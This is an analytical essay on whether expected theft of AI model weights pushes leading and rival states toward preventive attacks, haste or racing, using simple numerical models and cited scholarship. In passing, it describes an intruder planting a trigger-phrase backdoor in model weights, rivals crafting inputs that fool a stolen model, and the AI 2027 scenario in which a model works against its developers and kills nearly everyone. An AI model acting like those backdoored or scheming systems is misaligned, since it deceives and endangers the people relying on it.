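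In the earlier numerical example of preventive war, the leader has a 0.8 chance of winning a war now, and war costs it 2. Suppose that its chance of winning is no longer certain to fall, and falls only if the rival steals its AI. If a theft would reduce the chance to 0.5, the leader is better off attacking once the probability of theft in each period exceeds about 15 per cent. If a theft would leave the leader behind, with a chance of 0.3, the threshold is about 9 per cent. If a theft would reduce the chance only to 0.7, the threshold is about 44 per cent.

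A leader expecting theft within months would pass all three thresholds. But the thresholds are based on the assumptions that the winner keeps everything forever and that the leader's losses from war equal only a fifth of the value of the whole stake. If those losses were 7 or more, no probability of theft would justify war, and the losses from a nuclear war would surely be greater than that. Fear of inferiority therefore matters mainly where the leader thinks it can attack without starting a nuclear war.

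The leader's loss may also be too brief to justify a war. The gap between it and its rival reopens once the leader finishes a better model, unless the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research.

### What an attack would have to destroy

An attack would help the leader only if it took away the rival's ability to steal or run the model. Mueller lists the possible targets of a preventive attack on an AI programme: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, factories that make products containing AI, the models themselves, and people from researchers to investors. The attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination, threats or psychological warfare. This list fits a rival that is building its own AI, which needs much more than a rival that steals a model.

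Stealing weights takes a team of skilled hackers or an employee with the right access. Hackers can work from almost anywhere. The employee is probably in the leader's own country, so an attack on the rival's territory would not stop the theft. Once the rival has the weights, it can keep copies in many places, and the leader could never be sure it had destroyed them all.

Data centres are a more promising target because their size and electricity use make them hard to hide. If China lost a substantial share of its best chips, it might need years to replace them. But the shortage that would make the chips hard to replace already limits how many copies of a stolen model China could run, so an attack is less necessary. Chinese companies also rent computing power elsewhere in Asia, and the United States would have to attack countries that had done nothing to it to cut that off.

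The rival could also steal the leader's next model, and would try harder to do so if its data centres had just been bombed. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack would presumably do less damage than a full war but might have to be repeated. A leader that relied on limited attacks would therefore risk a wider war each time, and the rival could still steal from it between attacks.

The leader would also find it hard to choose when to attack. If it attacked before a theft, it would be attacking a country for something it hadn't yet done, and if it waited until after one, it might not know for months that anything was missing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to preventive attacks on AI programmes in general, on the grounds that there is no obvious threshold for launching one and that intelligence about a rival's progress is too unreliable to justify a war.

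These objections are weaker against cheap, secret methods. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI targets cost very little, and that a state has little reason not to try a cheap attack even if it will probably fail. Expected theft could therefore lead the United States to hack into Chinese data centres or damage their power supplies long before it considered a missile strike. But Mueller also warns that preventive action between the United States and China could escalate, directly or indirectly, into a major war.

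### Can the leader use its advantage before losing it?

A better AI system gives the leader an advantage over its rival only once the leader has turned it into something it can use, such as improved weapons, access to the rival's networks or a more productive economy. The time this takes is the conversion time. If it is much longer than the expected time until theft, the leader will probably lose its monopoly before gaining that advantage.

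Suppose a theft is equally likely in every month and the average wait for one is six months. The chance that the leader finishes converting its lead before a theft is then *e*^(−*C*/6), where *C* is the conversion time in months and *e* is about 2.718. That chance is about 61 per cent for a three-month conversion and about 2 per cent for a 24-month conversion.

The leader could try to improve its chances by working faster or by attacking. The table shows what happens if it completes the conversion in a quarter less time, or if it instead begins with an attack that prevents theft for a full year.

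| Conversion time | Chance of finishing before a theft | If the leader takes a quarter less time | If an attack prevents theft for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% | 69% | 100% |
| 6 months | 37% | 47% | 100% |
| 12 months | 14% | 22% | 100% |
| 24 months | 2% | 5% | 14% |

With a 24-month conversion, neither hurrying nor attacking helps the leader much. Hurrying adds 3 percentage points, and an attack that worked perfectly for a year adds 12. The leader would need to attack again a year later to be sure of finishing.

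With a three-month conversion, the leader will probably finish in time without attacking. An attack helps most when the conversion takes about as long as the attack delays theft, which is 12 months in the table. In that case, attacking raises the chance of success from 14 to 100 per cent. A leader would be most tempted to attack if it thought the conversion would take about a year, expected a theft within months and believed that an attack could prevent theft for that year.

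The calculation leaves out the rival's own progress. If the rival would match the model on its own in six months, a 12-month conversion comes too late even if nothing is stolen. An attack would then have to stop the rival's research as well as its spying. The calculation also treats the first theft as the end of the lead, which is too pessimistic if the leader soon has a better model. Finally, it assumes a constant risk of theft, although a rival would probably try hardest once it understood how valuable the model was.

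The evidence suggests that turning AI capabilities into military power is usually slow. Mueller expects that after AGI arrives, major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to integrate it widely. Fearon explains that ideas for new weapons take time to become useful because somebody has to solve the engineering problems, build the weapons in quantity and train people or robots to use them. If this process takes three years and the average wait for a theft is six months, the leader's chance of finishing before a theft is about one in 400.

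Software can be ready to use much sooner than military hardware. A system like Mythos Preview needs no factory or new army unit, so a leader could use it for spying or sabotage within days or weeks. A system that speeds up AI research is useful at once. Expected theft is therefore a stronger reason to hurry with computer attacks and AI research than with ships, aircraft or missiles.

A short lead also reduces what the leader can gain by hurrying. If conversion takes three months and the average wait before theft is six months, the leader can expect about 3.6 months in which only it has a usable advantage. If the average wait is 24 months, it can expect about 21 months. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. A government that accepted this view would have less reason to fight for a lead, since even a successful attack might gain it only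 a few months.

The exception is a lead that the leader could make permanent. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Theft after that point would no longer matter, so every month before then would be extremely valuable.

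Fearon doubts that AGI could give any state this kind of power over a country with well-prepared nuclear forces. He argues that even a vastly improved defence industry would give the United States little ability to take over or coerce North Korea. If he is right, a leader that hurried to gain a decisive advantage would take risks for something it couldn't get. But Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe about the technology. He lists the powers that enthusiasts have claimed for AGI, including attacks that no other state could resist and a complete defence against nuclear missiles. A leader that believed those claims might think an attack was worthwhile and safe.

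### Haste without war

A leader that expects theft can hurry without attacking anyone. It can make demands while it is still ahead, give AI a military role early or spend less time on safety tests. None of these requires deciding to go to war, so leaders may choose them more readily than an attack.

Beliefs about the advantage of moving first seem to matter too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND role-playing exercise about an AI crisis, in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that bypassed the normal process of government. This is weak evidence about real decisions, because players don't face the consequences of their choices, but it suggests that officials might argue for haste before anybody knew whether moving first would help.

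The leader might make coercive demands, such as that the rival close some of its data centres or give way in a territorial dispute. A short lead makes such demands less effective, because a rival that expects to steal the leader's system within six months can delay its answer until it has done so. The leader also couldn't rely on a concession, since the rival might withdraw it once the two were equal. Fearon adds that a nuclear-armed state can answer a threat on an important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. The leader therefore has most reason to demand things that the rival can hand over quickly and can't easily take back.

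The leader might give AI a role in choosing targets or running military networks before officers know how far they can trust it. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that people may rely on it too much. They add that opponents can manipulate current AI systems with carefully designed inputs.

Theft would make that weakness worse, because a rival with a copy of the weights could test millions of inputs in private until it found ones that fooled the system. If the leader's armed forces used the same model, the rival would already know how to mislead it. A leader that expects theft therefore has a reason to keep that model out of its weapons, or at least to change it substantially first.

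**Less safety testing.** A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, even if the developer hasn't finished testing the model. Suppose the leader needs three months to test a model and three more to convert it. In the six-month example, testing reduces the leader's chance of finishing before a theft from 61 to 37 per cent. If conversion takes 24 months, the same tests reduce the chance by less than 1 percentage point, so the leader gains almost nothing by skipping them.

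Expected theft is therefore a poor argument for cutting tests on slow military projects, though it could be a tempting one for cyber tools and automated research. If the leader skips the tests and the rival steals the model, both countries will be running a system that may have dangerous faults the tests could have caught.

Companies already have reasons other than theft to hurry. Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues that competition encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that commercial developers are already doing so. In a RAND model of the race to AGI, developers continue to have reasons to speed up until they find a way to coordinate, even though everyone shares the risks. Expected theft adds to this pressure if a government thinks, as Amodei argued, that it can slow down only by as much as it is ahead.

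*AI 2027*, a story about the near future that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how several of these responses could follow a theft. In the story, China steals the weights of the best model built by OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. The American president responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI developer, but they do little damage because China has concentrated and protected its computers. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Later, American officials draw up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres.

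The story's most serious example of haste concerns safety. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that a newer model is working against them, while China is only about two months behind. A committee of company executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using the model. In one of the story's two endings, they keep using it, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

The story's writers chose each response, so it isn't evidence that a real government would act this way. The story also assumes very fast conversion, with AI doing most of the research and each new model improving the next within months. If conversion took several years, a two-month pause would set the United States back very little, and the committee's main argument for continuing would be much weaker.

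## Does expected theft leave anyone open to a disarming attack?

An air force whose bombers are destroyed on the ground has little left to fight with, but a developer whose weights are stolen by a rival still has them, and its model works as well as before. The lead that people say an AI leader must "use or lose" is its position as the only one with the capability.

Theft still reduces the leader's power relative to the rival's, which can strengthen a preventive motive. But preemptive pressure depends on how much better a state does by striking first than by being struck first, and copying a file doesn't change that difference. If a theft lowers the leader's chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.5, the drop is the same whichever side attacks first.

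In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A reader commented that theft is arguably "a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does reduce the leader's advantage, but the leader can still do everything it could do before.

The exception is a leader whose armed forces rely on the stolen model, because the theft itself could make them vulnerable. The rival could test its copy to learn how to fool the model. If it found a way to make the leader's air defences ignore incoming missiles, it would have a reason to attack before the leader changed the model. It is unknown how well such a trick would work against real radars, where human operators and older software work alongside the model.

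### Can an intruder who copies the weights also destroy them?

An intruder needs read access to copy the weights and write access to delete or alter them, and taking over an administrator's account may provide both. Deletion would be obvious, but a careful alteration, such as one that made the model write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appeared, might go unnoticed.

The owner of a network often can't tell whether an intruder is preparing an attack, taking a precaution or just spying. Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, explains why this could be dangerous. A state that wants to be able to damage a rival's network in a future war has to break in long beforehand to study the network and build a weapon to suit it. States also break in to defend themselves. The US National Security Agency, for example, once got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned whom they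 had attacked, whom they planned to attack next and with what tools. A government that discovers an intruder and assumes the worst may escalate or strike first.

Buchanan adds that even a defensive intrusion can turn into a destructive attack. In several well-known attacks, including those on the oil company Saudi Aramco and the film studio Sony Pictures, hackers erased the data on large numbers of computers. He argues that these attacks needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires.

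Backups remove much of the danger to finished weights. A developer can keep an offline copy and restore it if an intruder deletes the original. It can also store a digital fingerprint of the file and regularly check the file against it, since any alteration would change the fingerprint. These measures don't help if the intruder corrupted the training data or the training program before the model was finished, because the backup would contain the same fault. An interrupted training run can restart from its last saved state, but a run that an intruder has secretly corrupted for weeks may have to start over.

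In this case theft reveals a vulnerability rather than causing it. A leader that expects hackers to copy its weights already believes they can get in, and should expect that some could also do damage. This doesn't apply to every kind of theft. Distillation gives the copier no access to the developer's files, and an employee with permission to copy the weights may not have permission to change them.

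Expecting theft might even make an intrusion less alarming. Suppose the leader sees a 5 per cent chance that the rival is preparing an attack, and thinks a rival doing so would have a 90 per cent chance of breaking into the leader's networks. If a peaceful rival would have only a 10 per cent chance of breaking in, discovering an intrusion should raise the leader's estimate of an attack from 5 to about 32 per cent. If a peaceful rival would have an 80 per cent chance of breaking in, because it wants the weights, the estimate should rise only to about 6 per cent. The drawback is that the leader can mistake a rival preparing sabotage for one that only wants to steal the weights.

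Governments have shown restraint even when an intrusion looked like preparation for an attack. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport organisations, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. It had kept access to some of the networks for at least five years. The United States responded by issuing public warnings and removing the group's software from hundreds of routers. This is good evidence that an ambiguous intrusion doesn't normally lead to war in peacetime, but weaker evidence of what a government would do if it found one during a confrontation over Taiwan.

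Experts also disagree about whether such intrusions make attacks more tempting. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues suggests that they could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides suffer them, because a state that suspects intruders in its own systems can't be confident its attack will work. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised, and that both sides might then expect to win. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on how suspicious the two governments already are.

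### What if the rival destroys the data centres?

A backup of the weights is of little use without chips to run them on. A leader whose military strength depends on running thousands of copies of a model at once also depends on large data centers, their power supply and the factories that make replacement chips.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* adds that Iran confirmed it had targeted the company. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

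The effects were local. Amazon groups its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones, so other sites can take over when one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and the company told customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame, quoted by Chan, said that losing one data centre matters little but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. Amazon expected a long recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

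The attack shows that data centres are easy to find and that ordinary security doesn't protect them, since guards and fences can't stop a drone. But it is a poor guide to what would happen to a leader in AI, because Amazon's customers could move to spare capacity elsewhere, whereas AI developers usually keep their best chips busy. An attack on many sites at once would therefore reduce the number of copies of its model the leader could run.

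How long the damage lasted would depend mostly on the chip plants. Suppose the leader's stock of AI chips would double every year without an attack. The table shows its stock after an attack as a share of what it would otherwise have had.

| Chips destroyed | Plants keep working: after 1 year | After 3 years | Plants stop: after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | 13% |
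| 50% | 75% | 94% | 25% | 6% |
| 90% | 55% | 89% | 5% | 1% |

If the chip plants keep working, the leader recovers quickly even from losing 90 per cent of its chips, because most of the chips it will have in three years don't exist yet. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes there would be data centres to house the new chips, and replacing buildings and large transformers can take years. The leader falls far behind if the plants stop, even if no data centre is hit. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is close to China and at the centre of the two countries' most dangerous dispute.

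A war might last only weeks, though, in which case the important figure would be the share of chips still working right after the attack. A leader left with a tenth of its chips could stop serving ordinary customers and give all the surviving chips to its armed forces. If military work had needed only 5 per cent of the chips before the attack, that tenth would be enough. The leader would also keep whatever AI had already helped it make, such as better missiles or repaired software. Because a single copy of a model needs only one or a few servers, the armed forces could keep some copies at bases or on ships. Data centres would be a tempting target only if the armed forces needed a huge number of copies running during the war.

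Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks nuclear weapons would discourage a large attack of this kind. Crippling the American AI industry with bombs or missiles would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties, and the United States would know who had done it. He is less confident about sabotage and hacking, which could be too small for a nuclear response to be believable, and the attacker might hope to remain anonymous. Sabotage and hacking are therefore the most likely attacks on data centres, but they are also the least likely to disarm anyone.

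Theft has almost nothing to do with this vulnerability, because the data centres would be just as exposed if no one had ever stolen a model. An intruder in the developer's networks might learn which sites matter most, but a rival could learn much of that from satellite images and electricity bills. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild data centres, move its training elsewhere or put its computers underground. These measures would help just as much against a rival that had stolen nothing.

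### Could AI find the submarines?

An attack that destroyed most of a country's nuclear weapons would be far more serious than one on its data centres. In a 2025 paper on superintelligence, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that a sufficiently advanced system could make such an attack possible. Rendall and colleagues cite them among the writers who fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to try to prevent this by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

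The worry about submarines has some basis in current research. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives an illustration, not a forecast, in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the sensors would then have improved as much as they otherwise would in a century. One possible path is through superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance and can be used to detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. Today's superconductors work only when very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea, and researchers are using AI to look for ones that work at higher temperatures. Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

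Fearon explains in Kreps and colleagues why even a very good detector would not be enough. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons at the same time, and destroy them all before any could be used. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions. An AI system might estimate the chance of success, but its owner could not check the estimate.

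Destroying every weapon is hard even when the attacker is very likely to destroy any given one. Suppose it must destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying all 110 is only about 33 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each, there is about a one-in-ten chance that something survives, and a single submarine may carry a dozen or more nuclear missiles.

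The defender can also make the search harder by building decoys, or by choosing its launchers' routes with a physical process such as tossing coins, which no amount of intelligence could predict. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a country could even put its missile submarines in a large lake, out of reach of enemy ships. Fearon expects that better missile defence would similarly lead states to deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as smuggling them into the enemy's country in advance. Russia developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part to respond to American missile defences.

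An attacker could also try to hack the systems that carry the order to launch. Fearon thinks this would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its opponent recovered. Nuclear forces already keep many of their computers disconnected from outside networks, and he expects them to do so more strictly if the threat grows.

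Rendall and colleagues object that people may be unable to judge what a superintelligence could do, much as gorillas could not have worked out how humans would defeat them. Fearon answers that if we allow AI any power that physics permits, we can hardly discuss policy meaningfully, and the only rational course would be to try to destroy all work on AI everywhere. He thinks it more productive to ask what a superintelligence would still struggle to do. His argument is strong against the claim that AI would make a disarming attack safe, but weaker if a leader would accept some risk of retaliation or thinks a missile defence could stop the few weapons that survived. Fearon accepts that AI could improve an attacker's odds until the defender responds. That response could take a long time, since new submarines can take more than a decade to design and build.

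If AI does threaten nuclear forces, the threat will come from the capability itself rather than its theft, and the rival will at first be the most exposed. The rival wouldn't learn where the leader's submarines were by stealing the model, unless the leader had trained that version on secret naval records. It would gain the software for a search, but not the sensors, satellites and attack submarines that a search needs. It could use its copy sooner for defence, by testing how easily the model could find the rival's own launchers. If the rival later built the equipment to search for the leader's submarines, both countries would have to worry about losing their weapons on the first day of a war.

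### From haste to mutual fear

Expected theft could also create a fear of attack indirectly, by encouraging haste. The leader hurries to use its advantage by breaking into more networks, making demands or giving AI a larger military role. The rival suspects that an attack is coming and puts its forces on alert. The leader sees the alert and starts to fear an attack too.

No government is known to have hurried because it expected a rival to steal an AI model. The case for expecting one to do so rests on governments' incentives and on role-playing exercises such as RAND's.

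The idea that the rival would interpret haste as preparation to attack is also conjecture. Much of the haste would be invisible, since a company can skip safety tests without outsiders noticing. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's new technology, and that knowing too little about a rival can encourage a preemptive strike. They interviewed senior national security figures, but this argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on evidence of how states behave. The argument implies that a leader working quickly in secret would be more frightening than one working just as quickly in the open.

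There is better historical evidence that one side's preparations can lead the other to raise its alert level. In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

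Such an alert has frightened the first side into action in some cases but not in others. In July 1914, each mobilisation helped to bring on the next. In 1983, Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the Western alert in response. A review for the American president concluded in 1990 that Perroots had made the right choice by instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

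Schelling's model of nervous opponents shows why these reactions matter. In the earlier example, each side's chance of attacking was 0.1 plus half the chance it saw of the other attacking, and both chances settled at 0.2. If haste raises the leader's starting figure from 0.1 to 0.2, the leader's chance settles at about 0.33 and the rival's at about 0.27. If each side instead adds four-fifths of the other's chance, the same change raises both chances from 0.5 to more than 0.7. Nobody knows how strongly American and Chinese leaders would react to each other in a crisis over AI.

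Rendall and colleagues say that worries about a disarming strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis even if such a strike were impossible. The editors of Kreps and colleagues similarly say that a government that hasn't accepted Fearon's argument may still act on its fear. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees a greater danger in mutual fear during an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

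The step from mutual alert to a deliberate attack has the least support. Reiter found only three preemptive wars in almost two centuries, and none was between two nuclear powers. To attack, a frightened government would still need to believe that it could destroy most of its opponent's nuclear weapons, or that it was about to lose its own.

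## Does expected theft calm the rival or hurry it?

How much a rival fears the leader's next AI system depends partly on whether it expects to steal that system. A state that feels sure of getting a copy has less reason to race or attack than one that expects the leader to have the system alone. The rival can judge its chances of stealing the system better than the leader can, because it knows which networks its hackers have already entered and which of the leader's employees spy for it.

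### Why a likely thief has less to fear from losing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to AGI serves no state's interests, not even the likely winner's. Supporters of racing usually assume that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without that advantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, losing would be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate everyone else and the losers might catch up in time. Stealing the winner's system is one way for a loser to catch up, though they don't mention theft at this point.

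Helen Toner, then interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a related argument about the leader in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said the United States was not on track to stop China from taking its best models at the last minute. If China can probably steal the most advanced model, she said, it matters less who builds it first, and racing brings less benefit. She didn't think this settled the matter, because a country also needs chips to run a model widely and to build the next one. But she thought people who want to accept risks for speed should keep in mind that China may take the result.

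Toner also saw little evidence that China's leaders were pursuing AGI with as much conviction as the leading American companies or DeepSeek. If she was right, China's government was not very frightened, so expecting to steal models could do little to calm it.

A simple game shows how a likely theft could affect both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to describe the view they oppose. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if neither does.

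In a version of the game with theft, a state that holds back while the other races has a probability *p* of stealing the result. A theft leaves both states with a payoff of 2, as if both had raced. The expected payoff is then 4 − 2*p* for the state that races alone and 2*p* for the state that holds back.

| Chance of theft | If the other holds back: race | If the other holds back: hold back | If the other races: race | If the other races: hold back |
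|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |

Once the chance of theft exceeds 50 per cent, a state that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. It should still race if it expects the other to race. Likely theft therefore makes mutual restraint possible, but doesn't guarantee it. The 50 per cent threshold depends on the particular payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their payoffs beyond how they rank the outcomes. The game also assumes that the two states are equally able to steal from each other.

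The Soviet Union hurried to build a bomb even after its spies had succeeded. Soviet intelligence had Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb by June 1945. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima that August, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build one. The description was of little use without plutonium, so the country still had to find uranium and build reactors. Stolen weights are closer to a finished product than Fuchs's description was, but the thief needs chips to run them. A rival that expects to steal the leader's models might therefore worry less about its own research while hurrying to build chip factories and data centres.

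### What changes when the leader improves its security

Suppose the leader's next system would reduce the rival's chance of winning a later conflict by 0.3 if the leader alone had it. If the rival is 80 per cent likely to steal the system in time, it has only a 20 per cent chance of suffering this loss, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to 0.24, four times as much, although the system is no more powerful. The leader also expects to gain more from building the system first, so better security gives both sides more reason to race.

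This assumes that a stolen copy offsets the rival's whole loss. If the rival has too few chips and the copy offsets only half of it, the expected loss is 0.18 when theft is likely and 0.27 when it is unlikely. The rival is more afraid in both cases than it would be with enough chips, but its fear depends much less on the leader's security.

If the leader announces a security upgrade in advance, it also gives the rival a reason to steal sooner. The rival's access to the leader's network is a short-lived capability, much like a secret software flaw. In the earlier example with a die, the holder of a flaw used it for smaller gains when it expected the flaw to stop working soon. Similarly, hackers who expect to lose access in March will take whatever model they find in February instead of waiting for a better one.

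The upgrade gives the rival a stronger motive for sabotage, but security that keeps out thieves also keeps out many saboteurs. Whether an attack becomes more likely depends on what the rival can still do and how much it fears the leader's system. Suppose sabotage of any kind would halve the rival's expected loss, but the upgrade makes hacking impossible. The risk that the leader discovers a hack and responds is as bad for the rival as a 0.02 drop in its chance of prevailing. The risk that a missile strike starts a war is as bad as a 0.2 drop.

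| Rival's loss if the leader alone has the system | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Gain from sabotage | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% (before the upgrade) | 0.06 | 0.03 | Hacking |
| 0.3 | 20% (after the upgrade) | 0.24 | 0.12 | No attack |
| 0.8 | 80% (before the upgrade) | 0.16 | 0.08 | Hacking |
| 0.8 | 20% (after the upgrade) | 0.64 | 0.32 | Missile strike |

In the first two rows, the upgrade prevents sabotage even though it makes the rival more afraid. In the last two, the rival thinks the system would leave it almost helpless, and the upgrade leads it to use missiles instead of hacking. The costs are invented, and a missile strike on a nuclear-armed leader could easily cost more than 0.32. If it did, the rival would not attack after the upgrade. But the example suggests that expected theft does most to prevent an open attack when the rival believes that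 lacking the system would be disastrous.

### Why early security might slow the race

The example compares a secure leader with an insecure one, but it also matters whether the leader becomes secure before or after a theft. Suppose an American company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and protects it no better than an ordinary commercial product. China steals it. The American government then takes charge of the company's security, so later models are safe. But China's research is now much faster, and the United States races to stay ahead. The theft has helped start a race, and the late security upgrade has removed whatever reassurance China got from expecting to steal the next model.

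The effect on the leader's timetable could be large. Suppose the leader has a system that does most of the work of AI research and could use it to reach superintelligence in eight months at full speed. The rival has stolen the same system but has a fifth as many chips. If it worked at a fifth of the speed, it would need 40 months. But the leader doesn't know exactly how the rival is progressing and can't rule out that the rival will need only five months, so the leader doesn't dare pause.

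If the system had been secure from the start, the rival would first have to build a comparable one, which the leader expects to take at least 12 months. With the same five months added, the leader would have at least 17 months before the rival could reach superintelligence. It would need eight for the work itself and could spend the other nine on safety tests or negotiating with the rival.

This depends on whether the leader would spend the nine months that way. An American company might not slow down, because it also competes with other American companies. A government that hoped for a decisive advantage might use the time to move further ahead, as the rival would fear. Better security slows the race only if the leader wants to slow down and the rival can see that it has slowed down.

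Theft may also discourage the leader less than the calming argument implies. American companies build models mainly to sell them, and they kept building them while experts such as Toner said publicly that China could probably steal them. A company can earn a lot from a model before anyone copies it, and can keep earning from it afterwards if the thief doesn't offer the copy to the company's customers.

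Better security also makes it harder for the rival to see how advanced the leader is. Imagine two states with equally good systems, each of which sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is far ahead. If that fear leads each to invest more, the other will notice and may respond by investing more still. Spies could have reassured both. Nuclear powers have reduced a similar fear by counting each other's missiles, but a state that steals a model to find out what it can do also gains the model. A leader could instead let the rival test its model without copying it, but it would be hard to prove that this was its best one.

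### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known theory of what a frightened rival would do is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, if every state expects its rivals to sabotage an aggressive bid for dominance before it succeeds, none should attempt one.

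Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superintelligence might quickly develop weapons to defeat every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. The rivals could not trust a promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes. The most likely route to such a lead is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A recursion could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even the leader's allies would have reason to stop it.

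Hendrycks and Khoja also think rivals could stop it. Advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, December 2025) lists several ways a rival could sabotage an artificial superintelligence (ASI) project, in order of severity. The list begins with cyberattacks on training runs, followed by covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. A rival could then escalate to assassinating leading researchers and firing conventional missiles at data centres and power stations. The most extreme options are nuclear attacks, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across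 the continental United States.

MAIM follows a preventive logic, though the comparison with nuclear weapons can suggest that it is about fear of a first strike. The rival attacks an unfinished project because of the power the leader would have once it was complete. A guarantee that the leader would not attack for a year would not remove this motive, because the leader could use the year to finish. The rival's distrust of promises about superintelligence is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

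MAIM also doesn't create the first-strike advantage that makes two frightened states dangerous to each other. Sabotaging a rival's data centres doesn't destroy its hackers or missiles, so a state that waits for the other to go first can still sabotage data centres in return. Both may still want to act before a particular project is complete, but that deadline comes from the expected shift in power.

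MAIM's supporters describe it in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "preventive sabotage", but Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a rival would see a state close to superintelligence as an imminent threat to its own existence. The Bush administration stretched imminence in a similar way before it invaded Iraq. Under the usual definitions, sabotaging a laboratory to keep it from producing something dangerous is prevention, even if the laboratory is only weeks from success.

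The sabotage is preventive because the rival wants to stop an expected shift in power. Stealing a copy of the model can make that shift much smaller, which weakens the rival's reason for sabotage.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics of MAIM doubt both that states would carry out its threat of sabotage and that the threat would deter anyone. In one of the earliest responses, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and called the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They add that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM creates the danger,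 but the problem of poor intelligence remains.

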